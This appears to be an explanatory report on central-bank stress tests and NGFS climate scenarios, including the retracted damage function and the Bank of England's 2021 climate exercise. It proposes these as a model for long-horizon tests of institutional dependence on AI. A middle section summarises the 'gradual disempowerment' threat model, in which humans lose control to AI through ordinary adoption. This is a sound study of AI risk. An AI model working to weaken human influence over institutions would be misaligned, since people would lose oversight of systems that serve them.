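# Climate scenario exercises as a model for long-horizon tests of dependence on AI

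## Capital stress tests, exploratory exercises and slow AI risk

In a climate scenario exercise, a central bank describes how the climate and climate policy might develop over several decades, and banks and insurers estimate their losses and say how they would respond. Many of these exercises draw on shared scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors. The Bank of England's 2021 exercise, the Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES), had no pass mark and led to no capital charge. Could the same method help people study slow AI risk, meaning harm that builds up over years as institutions come to depend on artificial intelligence and people lose influence over those institutions?

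Climate scenario exercises are an attractive model for AI because climate change and growing dependence on AI both move too slowly for a test built around one bad recession, and neither has a past episode from which losses could be read directly. But central banks also run a much better-known exercise, the capital stress test, which has a pass mark and a regular schedule. It is the obvious alternative model for AI, and climate exercises are easiest to understand once the reader knows which of its features they leave out.

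### How a capital stress test works

A capital stress test checks whether banks would keep enough capital through a severe recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and takes losses first, before depositors or other lenders lose anything. Supervisors watch the core of it most closely, a measure called Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), and express it as a ratio:

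CET1 ratio = CET1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, each weighted by its risk, so a shaky business loan counts for much more than a safe government bond. A recession lowers the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets because losses reduce capital and the remaining loans become riskier, which raises risk-weighted assets.

The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) sets out that year's test scenario, which runs for five years from the end of 2024. World trade fragments, gas prices rise by 300%, and inflation pushes the Bank's interest rate to 8%. UK output falls by 5%, unemployment reaches 8.5% and house prices drop by 28%. The Bank does not expect this to happen. Its staff base the size of the shocks on past recessions and make them harsher when credit and asset prices are booming, so that banks build up capital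 then and can draw on it in a downturn.

Seven banking groups, which account for 75% of lending to the UK economy, then estimated what the scenario would do to their income, loans and trading positions. The Bank ran its own models and adjusted the banks' figures where it disagreed. The banks could also propose protective actions, such as cutting dividends and bonuses, and the Bank rejected any it found unrealistic. It also required the banks to assume that they would keep lending to creditworthy customers. Otherwise a bank could protect its capital ratio by cutting off credit, and if every bank did that the recession would get worse.

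Together, these give a path for the capital ratio, and its lowest point is the key result. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the combined ratio for the seven banks starts at 14.5% and falls to a low of 11.0% in the first year.

| Step | Effect on the CET1 ratio |
|---|---|
| Starting point, end of 2024 | 14.5% |
| Income minus running costs | +3.3 points |
| Losses on loans | −3.3 points |
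| Losses on trading and investments | −2.0 points |
| Misconduct and operational losses | −0.4 points |
| Riskier assets, tax and payouts | −1.9 points |
| Extraordinary actions by the banks | +0.8 points |
| Low point, first year | 11.0% |

Without the banks' ordinary income, losses of this size would have taken the ratio well below 11%.

The Bank then compares the low point with the hurdle rate, the minimum capital ratio it expects a bank to stay above during the stress. The hurdle is usually the legal minimum, which a bank must meet at all times, plus a systemic risk buffer, the extra capital that the biggest banks hold because their failure would do the most damage. For the seven banks together, that sum was 7.8%. In 2025 the Bank used only the legal minimum, which was 6.2%, but every bank stayed above the usual hurdle too. Barclays came closest to its own minimum, with a low point of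 9.3% against 7.2%. The Bank expects to return to the higher standard in future tests.

An accounting rule prompted the change. Since 2018 major UK banks have had to set money aside for expected losses on all their loans, rather than waiting for evidence that a loan had gone bad. Total losses over a recession stay the same, but they appear earlier in the accounts, so capital falls further at its low point. For some years the Bank adjusted the hurdle to compensate. In 2025 it dropped that adjustment and changed other parts of the test, such as by moving the worst of the recession later.

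Deloitte's *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST* concludes that the combined changes made the exercise less severe. The fall of 3.5 points matched the fall in the 2022–23 test but was well short of the 5.2 points in 2019. The Bank says that its tolerance for risk has not changed and that it was offsetting a distortion. Both could be right, because the scenario got milder while the accounting got harsher. Even so, the pass mark has moved several times, although banking has an agreed measure of safety and a long record of recessions to consult.

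The last step is setting capital buffers, which are capital that a bank holds above its minimum and may run down in bad times. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considers the test results when it sets one buffer for the whole system, which it left at 2% in December 2025. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank that supervises individual firms, uses the results as one input when it sets a further buffer for each bank. Neither body uses a formula to set these buffers. If a bank falls below the hurdle and has too little capital to absorb a larger buffer, it may have to improve its position.

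Stress tests now rarely lead to banks having to raise capital. No bank had to strengthen its capital after the 2025 test, and the Bank of England noted in 2024 that it had not asked any participant for a plan to raise capital because of a stress test since 2016. This could be a sign of success, with banks holding plenty of capital partly because they know the test is coming. At the low point of the 2025 test, they still had about £60 billion more than the minimum plus systemic buffers, about £45 billion of it because they had started with more than the rules required. But investors and credit rating agencies also push banks to hold extra capital, so the surplus is not all due to the test.

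The whole procedure depends on data. The Bank can estimate, for example, that a further 10-point fall in house prices would roughly double losses on UK mortgages, because it knows how large the loans are relative to the value of the homes that secure them. Even so, it warns that real periods of stress are few and that the results rest on many judgements. The method has much less evidence to draw on for a risk with no such periods.

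### Exercises without a pass mark

In October 2015, the Bank of England announced a stress-testing framework with two parts. One was an annual capital stress test tied to the financial cycle, the swing between booms and busts in credit and asset prices. The other was an exploratory scenario every second year, covering risks unrelated to that cycle.

An exploratory exercise is one that supervisors run to learn about a poorly understood risk, with no hurdle rate and no direct capital consequence. The 2017 exercise looked at how banks would cope with persistently low interest rates and growing competition in retail banking. The 2019 exercise turned to liquidity, a bank's ability to meet withdrawals and payments as they fall due, under a severe and widespread strain; the Bank paused it during the Covid pandemic and published some key findings in March 2021. The climate exercise was the third.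 (The Bank of England's *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies*, its current web summary, has the 2019 exercise as the first of the series, but the Bank's 2024 framework counts all three.)

Low interest rates are an instructive first subject because they reduce a bank's margins year after year, and the bank's response, such as a move into riskier lending, may matter more than the initial loss. A test that compares a bank's lowest capital level with a set threshold is badly suited to this problem, because the supervisor wants to know how the bank would change.

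The UK's main capital stress test for banks is no longer annual. The last annual test under the old framework took place in 2022–23. Under the approach the Bank of England published in November 2024, the main test happens every other year, starting with 2025. In the years between, the Bank may run less demanding exercises that rely mostly on its own models, as it did in 2024. The Bank reasoned that banks now hold far more capital than they did after the 2008 financial crisis, so it was learning less and less from repeating the full exercise every year, while each round took eleven months and much of the banks' time.

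The frequency of bank stress tests varies elsewhere. In the United States, the Federal Reserve tests the largest banks every year and some smaller ones every two years. The European Banking Authority coordinates an EU-wide test every two years, most recently in 2025. So a recurring test of dependence on AI, if modelled on bank stress tests, need not be yearly.

The Bank kept exploratory exercises in the 2024 overhaul but dropped the fixed two-year schedule. It now times them according to the risks it sees, and reserves them for structural changes and for emerging risks with little precedent. Its examples of such emerging risks are demographic change, climate change and the adoption of artificial intelligence.

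The 2024 framework lets the designers of these exercises use several scenarios at once. They may also run further rounds, either to reveal how the scenario has developed or to see what happens when firms react to one another. They may also start from a bad outcome and look for the combination of assumptions that would produce it. The Bank usually publishes only totals for the whole group. It prefers to have firms take part when a risk is new, because its own models capture little about such a risk and the firms at least know their own business.

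Capital stress tests and exploratory exercises are slightly less distinct than their names suggest. The Bank says that any stress test can inform decisions about capital buffers, and that its weight depends on the risk and the design. An exploratory exercise has no pass mark, but supervisors still read each bank's answers and can take them into account in those decisions.

### What slow AI risk means

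AI dependence is the degree to which firms or institutions could no longer perform a function without AI systems. A lender that has let its credit officers go and uses a model to approve every loan is dependent even if the model works perfectly, because it has nobody left who could do the job. Slow AI risk is the harm that may follow, without any single event triggering it, as this dependence spreads and people lose influence along with it.

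*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for taking that risk seriously. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control through ordinary improvements in AI and ordinary decisions to use it, without deliberate misuse or a sudden seizure of control by AI systems. Most writing about catastrophic AI risk concerns one of those two dangers.

They start by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they think, is that these systems cannot run without people. Wages make up around 60% of US output and consumer spending around 70%, so firms need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Every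 society has needed people in these ways, so it is easy to overlook how much that need protects them.

This protection would erode if AI systems did most of the work. Money would no longer flow mainly to workers, so what people want would have less influence on what the economy produces. Governments that live off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as an existing example of governments that need their people less and answer to them less.

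Several feedback loops would drive the process. The simplest is competition, in which a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't, and the same goes for countries. A second loop involves skills. Once people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training for it and students stop learning it. The supply of capable humans then shrinks, which makes automation harder to avoid. This loop is closer than anything else in the paper to AI dependence as a supervisor might measure it, because firms keep records of their training budgets and hiring plans.

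Other feedback loops run between systems. Companies that profit from AI can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier for AI to spread further. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, it would solve the problem of lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Nobody would be able to point to the moment things went wrong, because they might look good for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment" in which the economy grows, crime falls, public services improve and elections still take place, while human decisions count for less and less. Every step makes sense to whoever takes it. In the 2025 bank test, capital reached its low point in year one, and everyone could see how far above the threshold it was. On Kulveit and colleagues'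 account, slow AI risk has no equivalent low point, and the usual indicators might improve throughout.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines the risk somewhat differently, describing gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. If there is such a trigger, a fairly conventional stress test could detect part of the danger by applying a shock to a system that already depends heavily on AI. Only an exercise that follows the system over many years has much chance of detecting the danger if there is no trigger.

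Any such exercise would also have to distinguish dependence from disempowerment. An institution is dependent on AI if it cannot manage without it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose influence over institutions that no longer need them. Dependence and disempowerment will often grow together, and dependence makes the loss of influence harder to reverse, but a hospital could be helpless without its AI systems and still answer fully to its patients and staff. A measure of AI dependence would therefore cover only one contributor to disempowerment.

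The evidence in *Gradual Disempowerment* is a chain of reasoning about incentives, supported by historical parallels. Individual links are well documented. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both policy and culture. But nobody has measured how strong the links are in combination, and the paper calls for work on estimating the degree of disempowerment.

The most direct challenge to the thesis comes from the philosopher Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they treat the public as onlookers. People have fought back before, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so AI will spread at different speeds and meet different resistance. Jedlička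 therefore expects branching paths, with reversals and open conflict, and thinks a smooth slide unlikely. The objection is sound, at least against any single storyline, but it doesn't rule out the risk. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. An exercise on slow AI risk would therefore need several scenarios, including some in which backlash or regulation halts adoption after firms have lost the ability to work without AI.

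## How the NGFS builds climate scenarios that span decades

An exercise on slow AI risk would need several storylines that each run for many years. The NGFS has been building such a set for the climate since 2019 and published its first scenarios in 2020. The current version, Phase V, came out in November 2024 and runs to the end of the century. The data are free, so a supervisor in Singapore and an insurer in London can start from the same figures. More than half of the surveyed authorities that had used the scenarios made further adjustments, according to the NGFS (2024) guidance note on using them. The Bank of England also adapted three of them for the CBES.

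Each scenario combines two sources of financial loss. Transition risk is loss caused by the move to a low-carbon economy, for example when a higher carbon price makes a coal plant worthless. Physical risk is loss caused by a warmer climate, such as flood damage. When governments cut emissions sharply, they increase transition risk but reduce later physical risk.

### Seven scenarios in four families

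The NGFS sorts its seven scenarios by how much of each risk they contain.

| Family | Scenarios | Storyline | Transition risk | Physical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Net Zero 2050, Below 2 °C, Low Demand | Governments act early and tighten policy gradually | Lower | Lower |
| Disorderly | Delayed Transition | No new policies until 2030, then abrupt action | Higher | Lower |
| Hot house world | Current Policies, Nationally Determined Contributions | Some countries act, but too weakly to prevent severe warming | Lower | Higher |
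| Too little, too late | Fragmented World | Some countries act late and the rest do nothing new | Higher | Higher |

The NGFS (2025) cover note to its explanatory papers puts warming by 2100 at about 3 °C in Current Policies, 2.4 °C in Fragmented World and 1.5 °C in Net Zero 2050. In Net Zero 2050, warming overshoots 1.5 °C by up to 0.2 °C around the middle of the century before falling back. The cover note rates the transition risk in this scenario as medium to high and calls its path "as orderly as still possible".

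In its main presentation of Phase V, *NGFS long-term scenarios for central banks and supervisors*, the NGFS (2024) says the scenarios are not forecasts and describes them as "neither the most probable nor the most desirable" futures. It assigns them no probabilities. Climate policy depends on political choices that nobody can predict decades ahead, and there are no historical data on how a modern economy copes with 3 °C of warming. Even with probabilities, a supervisor may learn most from an unlikely future that would hurt the banks badly. But without them, a bank can't calculate an expected loss by averaging its losses across the scenarios.

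The NGFS isn't entirely neutral between its futures, though. The same presentation lists "What should happen?" among the questions the scenarios answer. The guidance note calls an early and orderly transition "the optimal pathway" for minimising losses, which is hard to reconcile with its later warning not to rely on the scenarios alone for a cost-benefit analysis of climate action.

### From policy assumptions to a carbon price

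Behind each scenario is a chain of models, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated assessment models | Population, economic growth, climate policies, technology costs | Emissions, energy use, carbon price |
| Climate model (MAGICC) | Emissions | Global warming |
| Damage function | Warming | Lost output in each country |
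| Macroeconomic model (NiGEM) | Energy use, carbon revenue, lost output | GDP, inflation, interest rates |

All seven scenarios start from the same assumptions about the world economy. According to *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025), world population reaches 9.5 billion in 2050, and global GDP, in 2017 dollars, rises from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion by the middle of the century and $641 trillion by its end. These numbers come from a "middle-of-the-road" pathway widely used by climate researchers. The scenarios differ in climate policy, and in one case in how much energy people choose to use, but none starts from a world that has stopped growing for some other reason.

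The Current Policies scenario includes only measures that governments had put into effect by March 2024. The Nationally Determined Contributions scenario adds what countries have pledged for 2030, whether or not they have acted on those pledges. The models leave out the possibility of governments weakening their policies, so Current Policies is less of a worst case than it looks. The NGFS observed in its 2026–27 strategy, published in July 2026, that the transition was losing momentum in several jurisdictions.

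The modellers feed these assumptions into three integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified economy with detailed accounts of energy and land use. Each model calculates how the world could meet a given climate target. REMIND-MAgPIE looks for the path that leaves people best off, and MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM looks for the cheapest energy system. Both assume perfect foresight, so investment in 2025 already takes account of the carbon price in 2045. The third model, GCAM, also favours low-cost options but bases decisions only on the near future. With perfect foresight, investors would prepare in advance for the sudden policy change in Delayed Transition, so the modellers solve the years before and after 2030 separately to keep the strict policies unexpected.

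The models also use different assumptions about technology. Solar panels in 2050 cost about $350 per kilowatt of capacity in REMIND-MAgPIE and about $1,000 in GCAM, partly because GCAM's figure includes some battery storage. The NGFS runs all three models to show how much the results depend on such assumptions. In the Net Zero 2050 scenario, fossil fuels fall to around 20% of the world's primary energy by mid-century, compared with roughly 67% in the Current Policies scenario.

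The carbon price a model produces is a shadow price, meaning the cost of avoiding one more tonne of emissions under the scenario's target. Suppose a model must cut a country's emissions to 100 million tonnes a year. It starts with the cheapest cuts, perhaps closing old coal plants at $20 a tonne, and adds more expensive ones until it reaches the target. If the last cut costs $300 a tonne, the shadow price is $300. A real government might get the same result with a $300 tax, but it could also ban gas boilers, subsidise heat pumps or set fuel standards for cars, and the single price represents all of these policies.

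The NGFS (2024) overview of Phase V gives a carbon price of around $300 a tonne by 2035 for a path to net zero by 2050. This price measures how strict policy would have to be and is not a prediction of a tax at that level. It is about $50 higher than in the previous version because countries had been slow to cut emissions, which left them with more to do in less time.

Using one price to represent many policies has drawbacks. The macroeconomic model at the end of the chain takes carbon revenue as an input and simulates the government spending it, even though some of those policies, such as bans, don't raise money as a tax would. A bank also can't use a general price to identify which of its borrowers a particular ban would put out of business.

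The three models divide the world into regions, 12 in two of them and 32 in GCAM. These regions are too coarse for a national supervisor, so an algorithm estimates figures for individual countries. It starts from each country's current energy use and moves it gradually towards the regional average, which it reaches as late as 2200 in some scenarios.

### From emissions to lost output

MAGICC, a fairly simple climate model, uses the emissions to project the global average temperature over time. It produces a range of projections because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide. The NGFS uses the median to estimate economic damage.

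The damage function then turns warming into lost economic output. In Phase V it has this form:

D = αT + βT²

D is the percentage of output lost. T is the rise in global average temperature since 2020, in degrees Celsius. The coefficients α and β differ by country, and the modellers use 1,000 versions of them to represent uncertainty.

An invented country with α = 5 and β = 3 would lose 5 × 1 + 3 × 1² = 8% of its output to one degree of warming after 2020. Two degrees would reduce output by 5 × 2 + 3 × 2² = 22%, so the second degree does nearly twice as much damage as the first. Suppose this country's economy produces $1 trillion a year today and would produce $2 trillion in 2050 if the climate stayed as it was. With one degree of warming, it would produce $1.84 trillion in 2050, which is $160 billion less but still much more than it produces today.

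The NGFS also measures losses against an imaginary economy without climate change. In its Current Policies scenario, world output in 2100 is about 30% lower than in that imaginary economy, which has grown by 215%. Growth of 215% makes an economy 3.15 times today's size, and 70% of that is about 2.2 times, so output still grows by about 120%. The NGFS presentation gives "more than 150%", which doesn't follow from its other two figures. By either figure, the world economy more than doubles by 2100 despite the projected 30% loss.

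Economists estimate the coefficients from past data by comparing how much a region produced in hotter and cooler years. Since the weather varies more or less at random, they can treat the difference as the effect of the weather. They assume that economies will respond to future warming as they did to past weather. The method can't capture extremes that have never happened, and it leaves out sea-level rise, which would add to the damage. It also ignores future adaptation, which would reduce the damage. Still, climate modellers have decades of data on weather and output, while there is no damage function for AI dependence.

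The equation covers chronic physical risk, the effect of gradual changes in climate. The NGFS models droughts, heatwaves, floods and cyclones separately, as acute physical risk. In a bad year under Current Policies, these would cost over 8% of world output by 2050, with droughts and heatwaves causing more than three quarters of the loss. The estimates date from Phase IV, and the NGFS now advises users not to add them to the chronic losses, because the new damage function already captures some of the same events.

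### From lost output to interest rates

The last model is NiGEM, from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London. It starts from a baseline without climate effects and adds the shocks one at a time, each on top of the previous result.

When firms have less usable energy, the economy can produce less. Carbon taxes raise consumer price inflation. Demand for fossil fuels also falls, which lowers their world price, helping countries that import them and hurting those that export them.

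The model then returns the carbon revenue to the economy. In orderly scenarios, governments invest half and use the other half to pay down debt. In the other scenarios, they use it to cut taxes. For Delayed Transition and Fragmented World, the modellers add a loss of business confidence by raising the extra return that investors demand by one percentage point in 2031 and 2032. The model's central bank sets its interest rate by a rule that responds to expected inflation and to how far nominal GDP is from its target.

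For chronic damage from warming, the modellers take the loss from the damage function as a target and adjust supply and demand in NiGEM until its GDP matches. They switch off trade and monetary policy during this step so that one country's losses don't spread to its trading partners. NiGEM therefore provides no independent check on the size of the physical losses, and any error in the damage function produces an error of about the same size in the GDP figures.

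The scenarios also include little feedback from economic losses to energy use. Except in one special run of REMIND-MAgPIE, a world that has lost 15% of its output to climate change uses as much energy as it would have without the loss.

### The retracted damage function

Phase I used three damage functions, which gave a range of results. From Phase II, the NGFS used only one, from a 2020 study by Kalkuhl and Wenz, reasoning that several models and an uncertain climate already produced enough uncertainty. That function used only average temperature. In its January 2024 guidance note, the NGFS acknowledged that the function omitted rainfall and any lasting effect of climate shocks on growth, and said that a replacement under consideration would substantially raise the estimated losses.

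In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which also helps build the NGFS scenarios. Using 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions, they projected that climate change would cut world income by 19% by 2049, according to Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*.

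Seven months later, the NGFS adopted their damage function for Phase V. It accounts for temperature variability, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme downpours, as well as average warming. The bigger change is that a climate shock can now hold back growth for up to ten years. Projected chronic losses in 2050 rose two- to fourfold, from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%, depending on the scenario. In the Current Policies scenario, Phase V's warmer temperature path explains only 1.5 percentage points of the increase.

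The jump would have been bigger if the NGFS had kept using pessimistic percentiles, which it had adopted because it suspected that the old function understated the damage. It switched to the median with the new function. Anyone who had been adding chronic and acute losses together saw little change, because the guidance note had put the Phase IV loss in Current Policies at up to 14% by 2050, close to what the new function gives for chronic damage alone.

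*Nature* published two critiques in August 2025. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. The paper had projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies, and they found that removing Uzbekistan brought the estimate close to those studies. Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, criticized the statistics, as Retraction Watch (2025) reports. Regions that share an economy tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 of them contain much less information than 1,600 independent observations would. Schötz argued that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

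Kotz and colleagues revised their analysis that month. On 22 August, the NGFS told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results". *Nature* decided that the changes went beyond a correction, and the paper was retracted on 3 December 2025. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2025) explain in *Retraction Note* that they had corrected the Uzbek data for 1995–1999 and allowed for links between neighbouring regions. The estimated range for damages by mid-century widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The probability that high and low emissions would lead to different damages by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%.

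The NGFS (2025) issued a statement the same day. It said that "users should be aware of the retraction" when they apply Phase V results, and repeated that the scenarios are not forecasts. It did not withdraw the affected figures or supply replacements. It said the estimates of transition risk and disaster losses do not use the retracted paper. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee and promised an updated methodology for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

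The central estimate fell only slightly in the revision, from 19% to 17%. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports that the institute's own researchers, using different data, get losses of the same order of magnitude. But Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores strong correlations between regions that are far apart. The EDHEC article also mentions a critique by Hopper (2026) on the website of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks. Hopper argues that adding up so many years of delayed effects exaggerates the losses.

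The 15% figure may therefore be about right. But a few years of bad data from one small economy could shift an estimate for the whole world, and central banks were using that estimate within months of its publication. The NGFS had made itself more vulnerable by going from three damage functions to one, because with three, the retraction would have removed only one end of a range.

Phase VI had still not appeared by early December 2026. The NGFS publications list did not include it in late October, and there has been no news of a release since. PIK's project page, *NGFS VI*, confirms that work on the update runs until the end of December but doesn't name a damage function. Until Phase VI is released, users who want NGFS estimates of chronic losses have to choose between a retracted function and one the NGFS itself considered incomplete.

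### Are the scenarios too mild?

Well before the retraction, many critics thought the NGFS was understating the danger. Their most common complaint was about tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, as when the Greenland ice sheet collapses. The damage function is a smooth curve and has no such thresholds.

The NGFS concedes the omission but says the effects of tipping points are very uncertain and often take centuries to unfold, which is longer than the scenarios cover. It adds that the climate models behind its physical risk estimates include some of the relevant processes, such as the loss of Arctic sea ice and changes in the Atlantic currents that warm Europe. It advises users who care about extreme outcomes to make the scenarios harsher themselves. In 2025 it published a note on tipping points, along with a variant of Current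 Policies in which the climate responds more strongly to emissions.

This defence is reasonable for an ice sheet that melts over 500 years, but weaker for anything that could happen within the century the scenarios cover. According to the guidance note, some tipping processes may already have begun. Leaving the adjustment to users also removes some of the benefit of a shared scenario, because banks that add different disasters can no longer compare results.

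The critics also think that the damage estimates are too low even without tipping points. The scenarios leave out migration and conflict, and the integrated assessment models have no financial sector, so a banking crisis can't interrupt the transition. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a report that urges the NGFS to publish ranges of damage, for example 44–88% at 3 °C of warming. The NGFS's figure for about that much warming is 30%, and Hopper thinks its method overstates the damage. Experts disagree so widely that it seems best to show several damage functions side by side, as Phase I did.

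A more technical dispute concerns the oil price. In the NGFS results that Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* examined, the price rose in every scenario, although one would expect oil to get cheaper if the world stops burning it. Mike Coffin, the think tank's head of oil and gas, called the rise "very surprising". This matters to banks that lend to oil producers, because those loans look much safer if the price keeps rising during the transition.

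Ju and colleagues explain that the integrated assessment models set the price of oil by the long-run cost of extracting it. Producers use up the cheapest oil first, so the cost rises with the total amount extracted and can keep rising even as annual demand falls. The models leave out short-term market conditions, including gluts. This explains the result but doesn't make it realistic, because producers with cheap oil would be expected to undercut the rest when demand collapses. In NiGEM, which comes later in the same chain of models, falling demand can lower world fuel prices. A bank could therefore find oil getting more expensive or cheaper in the same scenario, depending on which model's output it downloads.

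### Why the NGFS added short-term scenarios

In 2025 the NGFS released its first short-term scenarios, which run only to 2030. The January 2024 guidance note had explained the reasons for them. Monetary policy, business planning and capital stress tests usually look three to five years ahead, so a path to 2100 is of little use for them. Long-term models also smooth out sudden events. A model built to find an efficient path across a century may not show a collapse in confidence that does most of its damage within two years.

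Under the fixed balance sheet assumption, firms project losses as if their loans, investments and insurance contracts stayed as they are today. This simplification is tolerable over three years but unrealistic over thirty, because borrowers will have repaid most of today's loans long before the losses occur.

The four short-term scenarios include one called "Disasters and Policy Stagnation", SDG News' *NGFS Launches Short-Term Climate Scenarios* reports. A different group of modellers built the scenarios, which don't use the retracted paper. Responsible Investor's *NGFS releases first short-term climate scenarios* highlights two new features: feedback loops, and compound physical risks, where several disasters strike together or in quick succession. The NGFS had also planned to combine climate shocks with the ordinary business cycle, so that a flood could hit an economy already in recession.

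This brings climate scenarios much closer to the five-year recession in a capital stress test. But it leaves out most of the physical damage in the long-term scenarios, and most of the difference between acting early and acting late, because these come after 2030. The NGFS has kept both sets of scenarios, and its current strategy is to improve them.

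## How the Bank of England's 2021 climate exercise was designed

The Bank of England published its plan for the CBES, *The 2021 biennial exploratory scenario on the financial risks from climate change* (2019), about eighteen months before launching the exercise, which gave banks, insurers and climate scientists a chance to criticise it. The IIF (2020), a global association of financial firms, expected the exercise to set a precedent for other countries. Comparing the plan with the final rules shows where the Bank gave way to its critics. The Bank launched the exercise in June 2021, collected the first submissions in October and published the results in May 2022, though it had hoped to publish them in 2021.

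### Aims and participants

The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) lists four aims:

- produce a coherent set of scenarios for assessing climate risks to major UK firms;
- help those firms get better at managing climate risks;
- measure how exposed the firms and the wider financial system are;
- find out how climate risks would challenge firms' business models, how firms would respond, and what that would mean for people who need loans and insurance.

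The Bank attributes all four aims to its launch document, *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (Bank of England, 2021), but that document contains only the last three. The first aim, which concerns the scenarios, seems to have been added later.

Much of the design is a compromise between two of these aims, measuring exposure and helping firms learn. Requiring every firm to use the same method would let the Bank compare their answers and add them up, but firms would learn more by building their own methods and making their own mistakes.

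Seven banks and building societies, which account for around 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses, took part. Five life insurers, with about 65% of their market by assets, also took part, as did six general insurers, which cover things like homes and cars and have around 60% of their market by premiums. The other participants were ten syndicates from Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market.

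The 2021 exercise was the first in which the Bank tested banks and insurers against the same scenarios. It included both because each makes assumptions about the other. A bank may treat a house on a flood plain as good security for a mortgage because the owner has insurance, while the insurer is planning to stop offering it. A supervisor with both firms' answers can spot this problem, which neither firm can see alone. Smaller firms did not take part because the modelling would have cost them too much, but the Bank published the scenarios for anyone to use.

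### Three scenarios over 30 years

Each scenario runs from 2021 to 2050. The Bank adapted them from the NGFS's Net Zero 2050, Delayed Transition and Current Policies scenarios. The carbon price starts at about $30 a tonne in all three.

| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | Tightens gradually from 2021 | Tightens abruptly from 2031 | Nothing new |
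| UK carbon price in 2050 | Just under $900 | Over $1,000 | About $30 |
| Global warming in 2050 | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| UK output in 2050, compared with an economy without climate risks | −1.4% | −4.6% | −7.8% |
| UK house prices | 7% below the path without climate risks by 2050 | 19% fall from peak to trough | 22% below the path without climate risks by 2050 |

In Late Action, the carbon price stays at $30 until 2030 and then climbs steeply. Companies abandon plants that still work, and about 1.5 million people in the UK lose their jobs. Unemployment peaks at 8.5%, the same level as in the 2025 capital stress test. The scenario therefore includes a fairly conventional recession ten years after its start.

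The No Additional Action scenario has no recession. The UK economy grows more slowly, at about 1.2% a year towards the end, and output falls further and further below the path without climate risks. The Bank of England calculates that the gap would reach 16% if the trend continued for another 30 years. Because the gap keeps widening, the scenario has no low point followed by a recovery, as a capital stress test does.

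The Bank gave Early Action and Late Action the same warming so that any difference in losses between them would come from the transition alone. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out one benefit of acting early, a better chance of a lower peak temperature. The Bank acknowledges this and calls the assumption a simplification.

National totals are of limited use to lenders, who lend to particular companies, so the Bank of England also supplied output paths for 59 UK industries. In Late Action, cement makers lose 82% of their output at the worst point. Electricity suppliers lose as much, but by 2050 they have switched to low-carbon power and recovered to 27% below their normal path. In No Additional Action, the losses are less extreme but affect bigger industries, such as real estate, which makes up 14% of the economy and loses about 11% of its output.

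The Bank also included some specific policies. In both transition scenarios, nobody can sell a UK home rated below band E, the third-lowest energy rating, from 2035. A mortgage lender can check its own loans against this rule, although much of the housing stock had no up-to-date rating. The Bank also made the prices producers receive for fossil fuels fall as demand shrank, so its transition scenarios avoid the rising oil price that Carbon Tracker found odd in the NGFS results.

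The Bank used the older function by Kalkuhl and Wenz to estimate damage from warming, so the 2025 retraction doesn't affect the CBES. The exercise is still affected by what the older function omits.

### Moving the late-century climate forward

Most of the physical damage from climate change would come after 2050, when the scenarios end. To include it in No Additional Action, the Bank brought later climate conditions forward into the 30-year scenario. Extending the scenario to 2080 would have required a much longer modelling exercise.

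Warming in this scenario jumps from 1.1°C to 2.3°C on the first day, then reaches 2.5°C after ten years and 3.3°C after thirty. These conditions could arise between 2050 and 2080 if governments took no further climate action. By the end of the scenario, a bank was therefore testing the mortgages it held in 2020 against the flooding projected for 2080.

The Bank also set No Additional Action at the 90th percentile of warming projections without new policies, so nine in ten of those projections are cooler. The other two scenarios use the median, according to the Bank of England's *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021). The Bank justified the harsher choice by citing uncertainty about both temperatures and damage, including damage from war and mass migration, which are hard to model and which the scenario leaves out.

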